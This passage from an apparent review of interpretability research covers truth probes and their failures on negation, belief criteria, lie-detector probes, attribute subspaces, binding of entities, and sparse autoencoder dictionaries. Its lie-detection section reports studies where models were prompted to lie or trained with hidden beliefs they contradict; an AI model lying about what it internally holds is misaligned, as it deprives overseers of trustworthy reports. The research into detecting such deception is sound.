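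For the original task, researchers could test the joint model by combining the two kinds of intervention. They would change the disc on E2 from "mine" to "yours" and check that the neurons for patterns ending at E2 switch off. They would then repeat the change while holding those neurons at their original values. If the board affects legal moves mainly through the rule neurons, the network should still predict most of the moves that were legal before the change.

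## Truth probes that pass their own tests and fail each other's

Othello-GPT's probes gave conflicting results until researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours". Researchers probing language models for truth found a similar conflict with the word "not". A probe could correctly classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Japan" as false, but misclassify "Paris is not in Japan". This matters because a reliable truth probe could reveal when a model outputs something it internally represents as false.

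### How researchers train a truth probe

Researchers start with statements they can confidently label as true or false. They run each one through the model by itself and record a layer's activation at the last token, which can carry information from every earlier word. They then subtract the average activation from each recorded activation to get a vector a, and look for a direction w such that the score w·a is positive for true statements and negative for false ones.

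Logistic regression adjusts w until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler method sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Many studies report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 if every false statement scores higher than every true one.

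### Success on new topics and failure on negations

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested a type of truth probe introduced by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network that reads a language model's activations. They trained it on LLaMA 30b's activations for statements about animals, cities and other topics, then tested it on scientific facts. Accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer, but fell to between 37% and 41% on negated versions of the same facts. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

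Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". Accuracy below 50% suggests the probes were responding to something related to truth, but often with the wrong sign.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found much better transfer in LLaMA-2 models. In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Training on city statements together with their negations also improved accuracy on negated statements about Spanish.

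"The Geometry of Truth" checked that its probes were not simply detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. For negated statements about translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

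Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses these directions. They showed it a Spanish translation, asked whether the statement was true or false, and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement. They measured how much of the gap between false and true statements this closed. For example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If the intervention raises the first number to 0.56, it closes 1.36/1.6, or 85%, of the gap. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

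| Training data | Gap closed, logistic regression | Gap closed, difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13% | 77% |
| Cities and their negations | 33% | 85% |
| Likely and unlikely text | 5% | 70% |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects on the answers. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its direction controls the output. A large effect on the output may not mean that a direction represents truth either, since the direction in the last row was learned from text with no truth labels and still closed 70% of the gap. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true translations are also probable ones. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would help to show whether the direction represents truth or probability.

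### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations by replacing the single direction with two. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for that topic and type of statement. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both types. Along t_P, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but the order reverses when the statements contain "not".

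Suppose, for example, that t_G and t_P are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. After we subtract μ, an activation has coordinates (τ, 2τp), so true affirmative statements are at (1, 2) and false ones are at (−1, −2). If we train only on affirmative statements, the difference of averages points along (1, 2), and the probe's score is the first coordinate plus twice the second. If we train on both affirmative and negated statements, the second coordinates cancel in the averages and the probe uses only the first.

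| Statement | Activation | Score from affirmative-only probe | Score from probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Training it on more affirmative statements would not fix this, because τ and τp are equal on all of them.

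The product τp is 1 when the city and country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a feature and called it "close association". A joint model can therefore have one variable for whether the pair belongs together and another for whether the statement is negated, with truth as their product, just as colour in Othello was a product of two variables. This reading also fits an exception that Bürger and colleagues found. True and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along t_G but not along t_P, which fits since two numbers don't belong together as a city and its country do.

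Bürger and colleagues used six topics and worked mainly with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where t_G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. They found similar pairs of directions in its base version and in versions of LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B. When they held out one topic at a time, a classifier built on t_G was 93.9% accurate. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mix of affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6%, so for familiar types of statement, balanced training data was enough without the special method.

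After Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Two teams that each study one topic could therefore report directions that are accurate on their own topic but largely unrelated to each other.

### Differences between layers and models

The relative sizes of the two directions determine whether an affirmative-only probe works on negations. If t_G has length g and t_P has length h, and they are perpendicular, affirmative statements separate along (g, h) and negated ones along (g, −h). The cosine of the angle between these lines is

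(g² − h²)/(g² + h²)

When h is much larger than g, the cosine is close to −1 and the probe labels true negations as false and false ones as true. When the lengths are equal, the cosine is 0 and the probe can't separate true negations from false ones. When g is much larger than h, the same probe works for both types.

Marks and Tegmark had seen all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false were opposite for city statements and their negations in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and finally the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured the change across layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. A probe trained only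 on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negations in layers 4 to 10 but worked well in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a stage in the model's processing, which Bürger and colleagues happened to study because they chose layer 12.

Depth alone does not explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, since they used the last layers of LLaMA 30b. Transfer also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so "transferred" may mean only slightly better than guessing. As a control, it tested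 probes on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, where the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes did not create the separation themselves.

They blame the language models for the failure on negation, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann blame the probes. The two-direction account partly supports both explanations. The sizes of g and h, which are properties of the model, determine whether the probe reverses, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate truth from association.

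Fine-tuning can change whether a probe trained on simple statements separates true from false negated statements correctly. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in the base versions of the language models OLMo 2 and Apertus, such a probe scored false negations higher on average than true ones. The gap (true minus false) was −1.28 standard deviations for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, it was +0.69 and +3.05. The base models had also answered "False" to almost every negated statement, and fine-tuning corrected this. The paper suggests that the base models' answers followed association and ignored the "not", but it did not check this statement by statement. LLaMA 30b is also a base model, which may help explain its reversed readings in late layers.

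### Four criteria for a belief

Even a probe that handles negation may track something other than what the model takes to be true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly correct on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
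- **Coherence:** the readings of logically related statements fit together, and rephrasing a statement does not change its reading.
- **Uniformity:** one method of reading works across subjects. If researchers have to reverse the direction for some subjects, that counts as a second method.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to decide what to output.

Use matters because a probe can extract correct answers that the model itself ignores. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His niece can forecast prices by reversing his advice, but he doesn't believe her forecasts or invest according to them. Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide evidence of use when a model labels statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein also want evidence from other tasks. For example, if researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help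 keep people dry" towards "false", a model that uses the representation should become less likely to recommend an umbrella on a rainy day.

The same representation has to meet all the criteria. Bürger and colleagues showed that t_G is accurate across topics, but they did not intervene on it. Marks and Tegmark did intervene on directions, but in other models. Together, these results don't show that one direction in one model is both accurate and used by that model, although Marks and Tegmark's difference of averages for cities and negated cities should be close to t_G, as it is in the numerical example.

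### Conjunction as a test of coherence

A coherent probe that can read "Paris is in France" (p) and "Proust was a French author" (q) should also be able to read "p and q". If its readings are true or false, the conjunction should come out true exactly when both parts do. If they are probabilities, the reading for "p and q" cannot be higher than the smaller of the two separate readings or lower than their sum minus 1. For example, if p gets 0.9 and q gets 0.8, "p and q" must get between 0.7 and 0.8. A reading of 0.95 would still classify a true conjunction correctly, but it would be inconsistent with the readings for p and q.

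Three probes trained separately, one each for p, q and "p and q", could all be accurate without reading the same variable. Requiring one probe for all three statements prevents this, much as a joint model requires one alignment for all its findings.

Researchers have mostly tested something weaker, namely whether a probe trained on single statements can tell true conjunctions from false ones. In the datasets of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, each part is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that half of the conjunctions are true. A probe that used only the second part would correctly classify all the true conjunctions, along with the 29% of conjunctions whose second part is false. Its accuracy would be 79% and its AUROC 0.79. Bao and colleagues report that their probes transferred to conjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B, but a probe that used only the second part would also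 have passed their threshold of 0.5.

Poulis and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a probe on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on single facts, negations and conjunctions. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, the average AUROC across the three types was 1.0 to the nearest tenth. A probe that ignored part of a statement could not have reached that average. Researchers would still have to compare the probe's readings for p, q and "p and q" in individual cases to establish coherence.

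A probe can also give coherent readings without detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without truth labels so that its readings for a statement and its negation are far apart and add up to 1. On LLaMA 30b, the resulting probes met both conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The last-layer probe had learned to detect "not", giving affirmative statements an average reading of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, whether they were true or false.

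Adding conjunctions would not necessarily expose this probe, because a conjunction contains no "not" exactly when neither part does, just as it is true exactly when both parts are true. Disjunctions would expose it, because "p or not p" is always true but contains a "not". A property such as "true in some imaginary world" is harder to exclude because it is perfectly coherent, so only accuracy can distinguish it from truth in our world.

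### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

A single truth direction does not work for all statements, including some quite simple ones. Poulis and colleagues tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on five-city lists like this one reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57. The truth of the longer statements was therefore readable, but along a different direction from the one learned from the shorter lists.

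Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three, and a probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. Here the activations of true and false sums overlapped heavily. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve these sums, so the probes may have failed because the models lacked the knowledge, not because they represented truth in a separate way. Longer sums also make longer statements, which could affect a probe.

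Poulis and colleagues also found that placing "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement made the best truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. Two teams studying the same facts in the same layer may therefore find different truth directions because only one of them included such an instruction.

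### Detecting lies

Bürger and colleagues also tested their classifier on lies. They gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct roles such as an estate agent selling a house that had hidden termites in one version and no problem in the other. The classifier sorted 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. However, the model usually lied when it had an incentive to and was honest when it had none, so a probe that detected the incentive could also have scored well. The classifier averaged 82% accuracy on the replies that were honest despite an incentive, but there were only six of these, too few to rule out that it was detecting the incentive.

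*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Bürger co-authored, removed much of this ambiguity. The researchers had three language models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They then tested whether eight probes from earlier work would flag the falsehoods or track the persona's beliefs. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt, so the prompt could not help distinguish them.

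The problem persists in larger models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs in training and contradicted them in their answers. Both probes did much worse on these models, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words. The fourth detector, which read the model's written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Cooney attributes this success partly to how the study verified the hidden beliefs, since the method favoured beliefs that appear in written reasoning.

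## Entities and attributes whose features must work together

To answer questions about Paris, a language model needs several properties of the city, including its country, continent and language. Researchers can search for each property separately and report a subspace for it. They can combine those subspaces into one account of the model only if changing one subspace leaves the other properties unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to test this.

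### Changing a continent and keeping the language

Suppose a researcher has found a subspace for a city's continent. She runs Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and, at the last token of the city's name, replaces the subspace's value with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". She then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the model should still answer "French".

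The benchmark scores both results. The cause score is the share of replacements after which the target attribute takes the value from the other input. The isolation score is the share of replacements after which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues covered cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, using questions that the model normally answers with 94% to 97% accuracy. They tested each subspace on entities or question wordings held out of the search.

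An intervention with no effect would score about 48%, because it would almost never change the target attribute and would preserve the others about 95% of the time. Several methods do no better than that:

| How the method chooses what to replace | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Directions along which activations vary most | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
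| Directions that a linear probe relies on | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Whole neurons, chosen by interventions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| The same, with multi-task training | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, with multi-task training | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The probe's low score is another case of information that researchers can read but not use for control. A linear probe on layer 7 identified the continent of unfamiliar cities with 96% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the directions that a layer 16 probe relied on, the model's answer about the continent changed only 21% of the time. The sparse autoencoder's score may be less informative, because its dictionary had 16,384 features, about a thousandth as many as the GPT-4 dictionary mentioned earlier.

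### Training a subspace to spare the other attributes

Distributed alignment search normally rewards a subspace only for changing its target. In the multi-task version, the training also penalises any change to the other attributes:

loss for continent = error in changing the continent + average error in preserving the other attributes

These are the scores for cities that the search had not used:

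| Attribute | Cause, ordinary | Cause, multi-task | Isolation, ordinary | Isolation, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 69% | 67% | 92% |
| Country | 84% | 66% | 30% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 52% | 36% | 86% |
| Latitude | 63% | 48% | 53% | 91% |
| Longitude | 57% | 46% | 50% | 93% |
| Time zone | 74% | 62% | 71% | 93% |

The ordinary subspaces interfere with one another. Using the country subspace to move Paris to Japan, for example, usually disturbs the city's other attributes too. A paper that tested only whether the country changed would have reported 84% success and missed this. Multi-task training raises average isolation from 51% to 90% but lowers the average cause score from 73% to 57%. The ordinary subspaces were evidently effective partly because they contained information that the attributes share.

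Multi-task training failed for verbs. The ordinary subspace for the past tense changed it 92% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 12% of the time. The subspace from multi-task training preserved the other attributes 88% of the time (its isolation score) but changed the past tense only 1% of the time (its cause score), so it has almost no effect. This may be because the attributes are forms of one verb, such as "expanded" and "expands". If the model derives both forms from the verb's identity, no subspace can change one without changing the other.

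Low isolation can therefore be a sign that attributes depend on each other. If the model works out a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language, although the benchmark counts that as an error. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, whereas language and continent could be separated. But a subspace trained to change the language also changed the country. A one-way dependence of language on country would not explain this, so a joint model may need a variable that both attributes share. Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, even though neither determines the other, perhaps partly because both answers are numbers. Time zones raise a similar problem of format, because answers such as "Europe/Moscow" usually begin with a continent's name.

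Even in multi-task training, Huang and colleagues learned each subspace separately, using the other attributes' answers but not their subspaces. They tried subspaces of up to 2,048 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, and three of that size would have to overlap. If two subspaces share a direction, setting the two attributes from different cities would mean writing two values into that direction. Isolation is necessary for combining separately located features, but only replacing two of them at once would show that they work together. Huang and colleagues did not test this. They could do so by giving Paris the continent of Tokyo and the language of Rio de Janeiro, then checking whether the model answers "Asia" and "Portuguese".

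How well features work together can also depend on the layer. The multi-task subspace for a city's country already had a fairly high cause score at layer 8, but its isolation score rose from 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16. A layer that is good enough for one finding may therefore be too early for a model that combines several.

### Who lives where

Llama2-7B learned the attributes of Paris in training, but when a text introduces new attributes, a model has to connect them with entities as it reads. From "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Peru.", a probe for names can read "Alice" and "Bob", and a probe for countries can read "France" and "Peru". The probes would give the same four readings for "Alice lives in Peru. Bob lives in France." Every reading is correct, but together they do not determine who lives where, which is known as the binding problem. If two people each have a country, a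 favourite food and an occupation, a complete set of single-property readings fits 2³ = 8 different situations.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed a solution in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They suggested that a model gives each person and that person's attributes a shared label, called a binding ID. The activation at each word is then a sum of two parts:

- "Alice" = content for Alice + label 0
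- "France" = content for France + label 0
- "Bob" = content for Bob + label 1
- "Peru" = content for Peru + label 1

To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the country whose label matches hers. When the researchers swapped the activations of the two countries, the model still paired each country with the same person, because the labels had moved with the countries.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used this idea to turn separate readings into propositions such as LivesIn(Alice, France). They worked with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their probes for single properties have one direction for each name, country, food or occupation, plus a threshold below which the probe reports nothing. To connect the readings, they also needed the subspace that carries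 the labels, which they found as follows:

1. They took a text about two people and moved the labels of the two names to their midpoint, and did the same for the two countries. The model then had to guess who lived where, so the correct country got an average probability of 0.5.
2. They pushed the two names in opposite directions, x and −x, and the two countries in opposite directions, y and −y.
3. They calculated how the probability of the correct answer depends on x and y together, and kept the directions with the strongest combined effect.

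Pushing only the names has no effect, because both countries still carry the same label. Suppose, in one dimension, that the probability is 0.5 + 0.1xy, where x is the push on the names and y is the push on the countries. With x = 2 and y = 0, it stays at 0.5. With x = y = 2, it rises to 0.9. With x = 2 and y = −2, it falls to 0.1, because each person now matches the other's country. The coefficient 0.1 is the mixed second derivative of the probability. In the full model, that derivative is a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, and its 50 strongest directions were enough to carry the labels.

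Finally, a lookup rule takes each country, food and occupation that the probes detect, finds the name whose activation is most similar to its own within the 50 directions, and joins the two into a proposition.

### How accurate the propositions are

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, with six facts about two people in each text. They then tested them on short stories that contained the same kinds of facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. The table gives the share of texts in which all six propositions were correct, with no extra ones:

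| Text | Asking the model | Probes | Probes with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0% |
| Spanish translations | 40% | 26% | 0% |

The last column shows how well the separate findings perform without binding. On template sentences, each single-property probe was at least 99% accurate, but with a random subspace the probes never produced a full set of correct propositions. The random subspace scored 0.33 on a second measure, which divides the number of correct propositions by the number that appear in either the probe's list or the true list. A rule that gave both countries to one person, both foods to one person and both occupations to one person would get the same score, with three propositions right, three wrong and three missing.

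Most of the errors seem to come from the single-property probes, and the rest from the subspace that connects them. In the stories, the probes found the right names 99% of the time, the right countries 92%, the right occupations 88% and the right foods 85%. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in 68% of stories, compared with 55% for the complete propositions. For the Spanish texts, the same calculation gives 35%, compared with 26%.

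The probes can also recover the correct propositions when the model answers incorrectly, so the propositions are more than a copy of the answer the model is about to give. When the researchers added the instruction "Always answer the opposite." to the template sentences, the model's answers gave all six facts correctly in only 7% of texts, while the probes did so in 98%. However, the subspace was more accurate when a person's stated gender fitted the stereotype for their occupation, although this bias was smaller than the one in the model's answers.

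### What the single-property probes left out

No combination of the name and country probes could have supplied the label, because each direction in those probes is an average over many texts. "France" belongs to the first person in some of these texts and to the second in others. Averaging makes the probe work for any text about France, but it removes the information about whose country it is. The joint account therefore needed a new finding, which had to be searched for and tested separately.

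The method does not read relations from the activations. The researchers assigned LivesIn to every country and LikesToEat to every food, which works because the texts contain no other relations. From "Alice left France", the method would produce LivesIn(Alice, France). The researchers' lookup rule also gives each mention of an attribute exactly one owner, so it cannot represent two people who share a mention of a country, or a country where nobody in the text lives. A model that understands such sentences must represent information that these probes do not capture.

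There is stronger evidence for using the label subspace to change bindings than for using it to read them. In texts about three people, swapping the subspace's 50 dimensions between any two names swapped the countries the model assigned to them, even though Feng and colleagues had found the subspace using texts about two people. Swaps using the comparison subspaces from distributed alignment search failed for the second and third people. But when Feng and colleagues used their own subspace to measure similarity, the results did not clearly separate the second person from the third. They suggest that the subspace includes some directions unrelated to binding, which would not disrupt a swap but would add noise to the similarity measure.

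The subspace also partly tracks the order of names and attributes. It works for "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", so it does not merely detect which words share a sentence. Accuracy held in most other arrangements but fell in a nested one. The model's answers also became less reliable when the order was unusual, so the subspace may reflect a weakness of the model.

A propositional probe reads from several words, whereas the Othello probes read all 64 squares from one activation. For some tasks, there may be no single activation that holds all the information. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B to read the contents of several boxes as a text described changes to them. The paper reports that the final token's activations do not encode the state of all the boxes. A joint model of such a text needs an alignment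 that covers many tokens, even if each fact is easy to read at one of them.

### Three ways to look up an answer

A label that matches Alice with France does not show how the model uses that label. Earlier studies had mostly described a positional mechanism. In this account, when the model is asked who loves pie in "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", it identifies the clause containing "pie" as the second and retrieves the person from that clause. The account predicted behaviour well in studies that used lists of two or three clauses. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 clauses and found two further mechanisms.

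They separated the mechanisms by choosing pairs of inputs for which each one predicts a different answer. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by the question of what Tim loves. The other text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and it asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second run into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer:

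| Mechanism | What the copied activation specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second clause | jam |
| Lexical | the clause that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |
| None of them | nothing | tea |

Word order explains why the reflexive mechanism is useful, even though the model seems to need the answer in order to point to it. These models can draw only on earlier words, so in "Tim loves tea" the activation at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, but the activation at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim". When the question is who loves tea, the model can follow that pointer.

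In Gemma-2-2b with 20 clauses, the positional mechanism controlled the answer for the first and last clauses. For middle clauses, it predicted only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from clauses near the predicted one. The lexical mechanism accounted for most of the remaining effect on the answer when the requested item came last in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism did when it came first. Nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. The positional account was therefore a good finding within the range tested, because a list of three clauses has only one in the middle.

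Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested the mechanisms one at a time. To check that the reflexive signal is a pointer and not the answer itself, they changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original. The copied activation did not make the model answer "cod", which is consistent with a pointer because the original text had no "cod" to point to. Copying from the next layer, where the model had already retrieved the word, did produce "cod", so the earlier failure was not due to a general inability to answer with words missing from the text. When the copied pointers had no target, the model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the right clause.

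The lexical and reflexive signals also originate in different places, since the model can form the lexical signal from the question alone but has to retrieve the reflexive pointer from the earlier text. In layers 8 to 12, the researchers stopped the word in the question from drawing on its earlier occurrence, and accuracy on questions that depend on the reflexive pointer fell to 6%. When they cut the word off from all the people and things in the list at every layer, accuracy on questions that depend on the lexical signal was still 90%.

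### Adding the mechanisms together

The three mechanisms can all operate on the same input, so the researchers built one high-level model that includes them all. Let p, l and r be the numbers of the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The score of the candidate in clause i is

score(i) = w_P × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_L(l) × [i = l] + w_R(r) × [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on clause p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation in it is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive signals each support one candidate, while the positional signal supports clause p and its neighbours. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of p, l and r and averaged the probabilities. They fitted the weights and the width on 70% of the combinations and kept some of the rest for testing.

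They measured how closely the predicted probabilities matched the network's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each clause in this task has three items, a musician, a type of music and an instrument, and the columns show which one the question asked for:

| High-level model | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
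| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, spread over neighbours | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, one clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the full model's average of 0.95 with 0.44 for the earlier positional account. This comparison overstates the case for three mechanisms, because the version of the positional account they tested gives one candidate all the probability and does worse than treating every clause alike. Letting position spread over neighbouring clauses raises the average to about 0.76, so more than half of the improvement comes from describing one mechanism better. The other two mechanisms account for the rest. The results of removing each mechanism are more convincing because they match what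 word order allows. The lexical mechanism hardly matters for the first item, which comes before the words the question mentions, and matters most for the last.

The similarity of 0.95 is based on average probabilities over the 20 candidates. It does not mean that the model predicts 95% of answers, and it is little evidence of how well the model predicts the answer to a single prompt. The formula also has no term for interactions between the mechanisms, although the researchers observed some. For example, the lexical signal had more effect when it pointed close to the positional one and less when it pointed close to the reflexive one.

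### A sum compared with a switch

Gur-Arieh and colleagues say they follow the method Pîslar and colleagues used for GPT-2's sums, but they add the mechanisms together instead of switching between them. All three variables have values and contribute to the answer on every input. The input affects only how much each contributes.

A model that adds the two signals and a model that switches between them make different predictions when the signals agree. Suppose there are three candidates. The positional signal gives the right one a score of 1 and its two neighbours 0.8, and the lexical signal adds 3 to the right one. If the probability of choosing each candidate is proportional to e raised to its score, the positional signal alone picks the right candidate 38% of the time, the lexical signal alone 91%, and their sum 92%. A switch that used each signal on half of the inputs would be right only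 64% of the time, because it would still make the positional signal's errors on the inputs where it used that signal.

The fitted probabilities alone cannot show whether the network adds the signals together or switches between them. Each probability is an average over 150 interventions, and a network that used position for some prompts and words for others could produce the same average. In a separate experiment, the researchers made the positional signal agree with either the reflexive or the lexical signal, and Gemma-2-2b consistently gave the answer both signals indicated. This fits adding better than switching, because a network that switched would still give some of the scattered answers that position produces in the middle of a list.

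The weights in this sum could not have come from the three separate accounts, because each identifies one clause but not how strongly the model favors it. Researchers also could not have measured the weights by studying each mechanism in isolation, because on ordinary inputs all three point to the same answer. They had to make the mechanisms point to different answers on the same input and observe which answer the model gave. With 20 clauses, the formula has 44 fitted numbers: 20 weights each for the lexical and reflexive signals, one for position and three for its width. By Muller's standard, the formula does not unify the three accounts, because it has more free parameters than they have in total. It is still a joint model, because it predicts answers for combinations of signals that the researchers left out when fitting it.

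The weights may also explain where the propositional probes performed poorly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that activations from middle clauses became harder to tell apart by position as lists grew longer. The label subspace in Tulu-2-13b is sensitive to order, which suggests that it carries mainly a positional signal. If so, probes that depend on it should get worse on long lists, even where the model still answers correctly using the other two mechanisms. Feng and colleagues tested texts with at most three people, so their results don't show whether this happens.

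The balance between the mechanisms also depends on the surrounding text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the clauses. The pattern changed little even when the text became ten times longer. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical signal was weaker, and positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first clause. The same three mechanisms can describe the longer texts, but the weights fitted on short texts would have to change.

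## Models of a whole network built from dictionaries or weights

Each joint model so far describes a single task, such as working out who loves pie. To combine findings about different tasks, researchers would need to describe them all in terms of the same set of parts. They can look for these parts by learning a dictionary of features from the network's activations, or by splitting the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights.

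### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, which training then adjusts. If a network had one correct set of features and training always found it, the starting numbers would not affect which features the autoencoder learned. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting numbers.

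Features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair the features of one dictionary with those of the other. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how active it is, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The researchers made two one-to-one pairings, one that maximized the average similarity between encoder directions and one that did the same for decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

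Further training runs slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in another run responded to characters inside longer words.

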